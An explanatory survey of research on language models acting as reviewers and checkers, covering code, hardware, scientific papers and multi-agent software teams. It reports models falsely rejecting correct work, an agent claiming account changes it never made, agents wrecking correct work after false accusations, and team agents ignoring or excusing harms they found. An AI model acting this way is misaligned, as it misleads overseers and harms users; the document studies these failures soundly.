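A model's accuracy can depend on whether it reasons before or after giving its verdict. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) asked 12 models to review 114 pairs of hardware designs, one correct and one buggy in each pair. Eleven of the models missed at most 3.5 percent of the bugs, but they rejected anywhere from 2 to 59 percent of the correct designs.

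The usual prompt asked for a verdict and then a reason. When Mahmud asked for the reason first and told the models to trace the design's logic step by step, the accuracy of three models rose by 11 to 16 percentage points, mostly because they rejected fewer correct designs. GPT-4.1 improved from 70 to 86 percent. A higher threshold for rejecting designs could not explain all of that gain. With equal numbers of correct and buggy designs, 86 percent accuracy requires a d′ of at least 2.2 under the usual bell-curve model, and GPT-4.1's d′ had been about 1.9.

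Telling the models to trace the logic after giving the verdict did not help, because they rarely changed the verdict once they had written it. Jin and Chen's longer prompt also put the verdict first, which may be one reason the explanations didn't help. Asking the same model five times and taking the majority answer didn't help either, since over 90 percent of the designs received the same verdict all five times.

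Better evidence can also help. When Farrag gave reviewers the results of running the examples in each program's requirement, false rejections fell by 1.5 percentage points and missed bugs by 0.5. The effect was small, but changing the threshold for rejecting programs could not by itself have reduced both errors. After the further search for bugs, however, the fall in false rejections was too small to distinguish from chance.

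Prompts can also tell a model what to check. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted errors in recent scientific papers and compared a one-sentence request for a referee report with 978 lines of instructions. On astrophysics papers, the long prompt raised the share of errors that Claude Opus 4.7 found from 37 to 53 percent, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 12 to 37 percent. GPT-5.5 found about 60 percent with either prompt. False-positive rates on papers without planted errors were below 10 percent for most of the 12 systems tested, which suggests that the models did not find more errors just by objecting to everything. But those rates also varied with the prompt, so the prompt may also have changed how readily the models objected.

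### When the author claims to have checked

Authors often describe how carefully they checked their work, and this can affect a reviewer's threshold for accepting it. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked five models to check restaurant recommendations against a customer's requirements and a set of reviews. Half the recommendations broke one requirement. The prompt always warned that the assistant making the recommendations was sometimes wrong, and told the reviewer to verify its claims. The researchers varied how the assistant described its own checking, from no description to a detailed one in which it claimed to have double-checked the requirements.

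A detailed account made the reviewers reject more recommendations, not fewer. Without an account, they caught 99 percent of the faulty recommendations and rejected 39 percent of the sound ones. With the most detailed account, they caught all the faulty ones and rejected 60 percent of the sound ones, while d′ stayed close to 2.5. Each assurance gave the reviewer another claim to confirm, and some models treated anything the evidence did not confirm as wrong. The assurances affected two versions of Claude Opus much less than the other three models.

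In about 60 percent of the false alarms, the model's response stated that it was unclear which restaurant a review was about. Labeling the reviews cut the odds of a false alarm by about two-thirds, and the models still caught nearly all the faulty recommendations. So badly organized evidence caused some of what looked like excessive suspicion. Auditors would have similar trouble with a folder of delivery notes that didn't name the customers.

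### Adding a critic

Another approach is to have a second model criticize the first one's review. *Adversarial Review* (2026) tried this on computer code and initially got the worst result of four methods. Its F1 score, which combines the share of real faults found with the share of objections that are correct, was 0.46, compared with about 0.50 for the others. In one case, the reviewer found a real bug and raised a few tentative concerns. The critic endorsed all of them and added another, and a judge decided that three of the five resulting comments were fabricated. In another, the critic dropped a real bug after the reviewer argued against it. Revised prompts raised the score to 0.53, the best of the four, so the details of the role mattered more than having a critic.

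It can also help if the critic has not seen earlier drafts. *ProofCouncil* (2026) describes a system for solving open mathematical problems. On one problem, a critic with access to the earlier exchanges accepted incomplete solutions seven times, while a critic without them rejected every one. Human referees agreed that the solution was incomplete. The IAASB wanted auditors to approach each engagement with fresh eyes for a similar reason. But a strict critic can also be wrong. On another problem, the critic rejected at every stage a solution that the referees considered correct apart from minor revisions.

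Researchers can also give a model a skeptical role by altering its internal activity instead of its prompt. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) did this with a "skeptic" setting that made a model less inclined to agree with users. On eight true and eight false claims, the model gave the correct fact every time, both with and without the setting. The setting therefore caused no errors on those claims, but the test could not have shown an improvement.

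### Questionnaires given to models

A company that gives a model a skeptical personality might use a questionnaire to check whether the change worked, but the results may not be very informative. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) describes a dissociation between language models' self-reports and their behavior. Gupta, Song and Anumanchipalli argued in 2023 that self-assessment tests are unreliable measures of a model's personality.

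This resembles the weak link between Hurtt scores and auditors' conduct, but the reasons may differ. A language model has learned from human writing how a skeptical person would describe themselves, so it could answer the questionnaire convincingly without checking work any differently. Nobody appears to have published Hurtt scores for language models.

How a model behaves in one task may not predict how it behaves in another. In a second experiment by Basta and colleagues, the models acted as customer-support agents who could change an account only for a verified user. Five of the seven never broke this rule, including some that had readily abandoned correct answers in the first experiment. Another model reported changes it had not made, which is a reason to check what an agent did instead of relying on its report.

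Researchers have also begun to give models audit work. *Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment* (2026) reports an experiment on how models respond to social pressure when making an auditor's judgments. Tests like this are more useful to an audit firm than a personality score. A firm could run a model on hundreds of old files with known outcomes and count both kinds of error, which would be slow and expensive with human staff.

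### Code reviewers in daily use

Researchers count a reviewing model's false alarms in laboratory tests, but people who use the model in ordinary work also have to read them. When Trębacz and colleagues prepared OpenAI's code reviewer for general use, they accepted that it would miss somewhat more bugs in return for more reliable comments. They argue that safeguards often fail because people find them too slow or noisy and stop using them.

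Users can still adjust the threshold with written guidelines, telling the reviewer to report only the most critical faults, as many findings as possible, or something in between. Giving the reviewer more computing time, by contrast, mostly improved its calibration and reduced false alarms.

By October 2025 the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 code changes a day from outside OpenAI. Within the company, programmers changed their code after 53 percent of its comments, and the figure was 46 percent for code written by OpenAI's coding agent. These percentages only roughly indicate how many comments were right, because a programmer may make a harmless change to satisfy the reviewer or ignore a valid point. They also don't show how many bugs the reviewer missed. Trębacz and colleagues report that fewer approved changes later needed bug fixes, which is better evidence that the reviewer caught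 real problems, though other improvements at the company may have contributed.

Other products have been less well received. In a 2026 study by Lin and colleagues, which Farrag cites, open-source developers rejected most of the comments made by CodeRabbit, an automated reviewer. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) examined reviews of files that contain instructions for coding agents working on a project. OpenCode found 3.9 percent of the flaws that human reviewers had raised, and Claude found 3.2 percent. In one case, OpenCode praised a file's folder structure even though the file referred to a folder that did not exist. The products may have found flaws that the human reviewers missed, but they also invented some objections.

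A false objection can do more harm when the author is also a model. A human programmer might dismiss the objection after a few minutes, but a model may change correct work in response. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) falsely blamed coding agents' correct work for later failures. The agents had no way to check the accusation, so they should have kept the work and asked for evidence, but across 14 models they damaged it in up to 60 percent of runs. Stronger models often did so even after finding the evidence that supported the original work. In a mathematics example from *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), a reviewer wrongly rejected the answer 17 and the author changed it to 7.

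### Teams that check less

Companies can also assign a project to a team of agents, which might seem safer because more agents see the work. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams, using five of Anthropic's Claude models. In one task, the agents built software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The software had to catch at least 95 percent of cases while keeping the average cost to $1,000 per patient.

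These goals were incompatible. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95 percent meant treating at least 27 people at $4,000 each. Even if the software sent the other 73 home at $500 each, the average cost would be $1,445. The agents had to decide how far to favor safety over cost.

Each team had a project manager and eight programmers. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's software caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with two other models and 5 points or less with the remaining two. But stronger models did not always have larger gaps. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap when the agents built a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation.

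The researchers attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to leave a problem to others in the group. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished software. When they did find harm, they were more likely to ignore it, excuse it or treat it as someone else's job. They did worse at both stages Nelson distinguished in auditors, noticing a problem and acting on it. Differences in testing, discovery and repair statistically accounted for 84 percent of the gap. That figure is less certain than the gap, because the researchers did not assign these behaviors at random and the model that labeled them had access to each run's outcome.

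Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when their instructions emphasized safety. Naming one programmer as safety lead worked better. That programmer was responsible for the whole system and could change any file. Across the models, having a safety lead raised the share of sepsis cases caught by about 26 percentage points over the ordinary team, slightly more than the single agent's 24-point advantage. The safety lead helped less with some models than others. The most reliable arrangement, which raised the share by 32 points, also had the project manager write a safety specification for everyone. An independent ethics lead had a similar benefit when teams of an older Claude model wrote consulting proposals.

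These gains don't necessarily mean the software became better at telling sick patients from healthy ones, because software that treated everyone would also catch every case. In this task, higher safety scores came with higher costs. The researchers wanted to restore the balance a single agent would choose, which depends partly on where the threshold is set. The safety lead did make teams test their work and repair faults more often. The written specification did not, and the researchers think it raised the safety score by making the agents more cautious.
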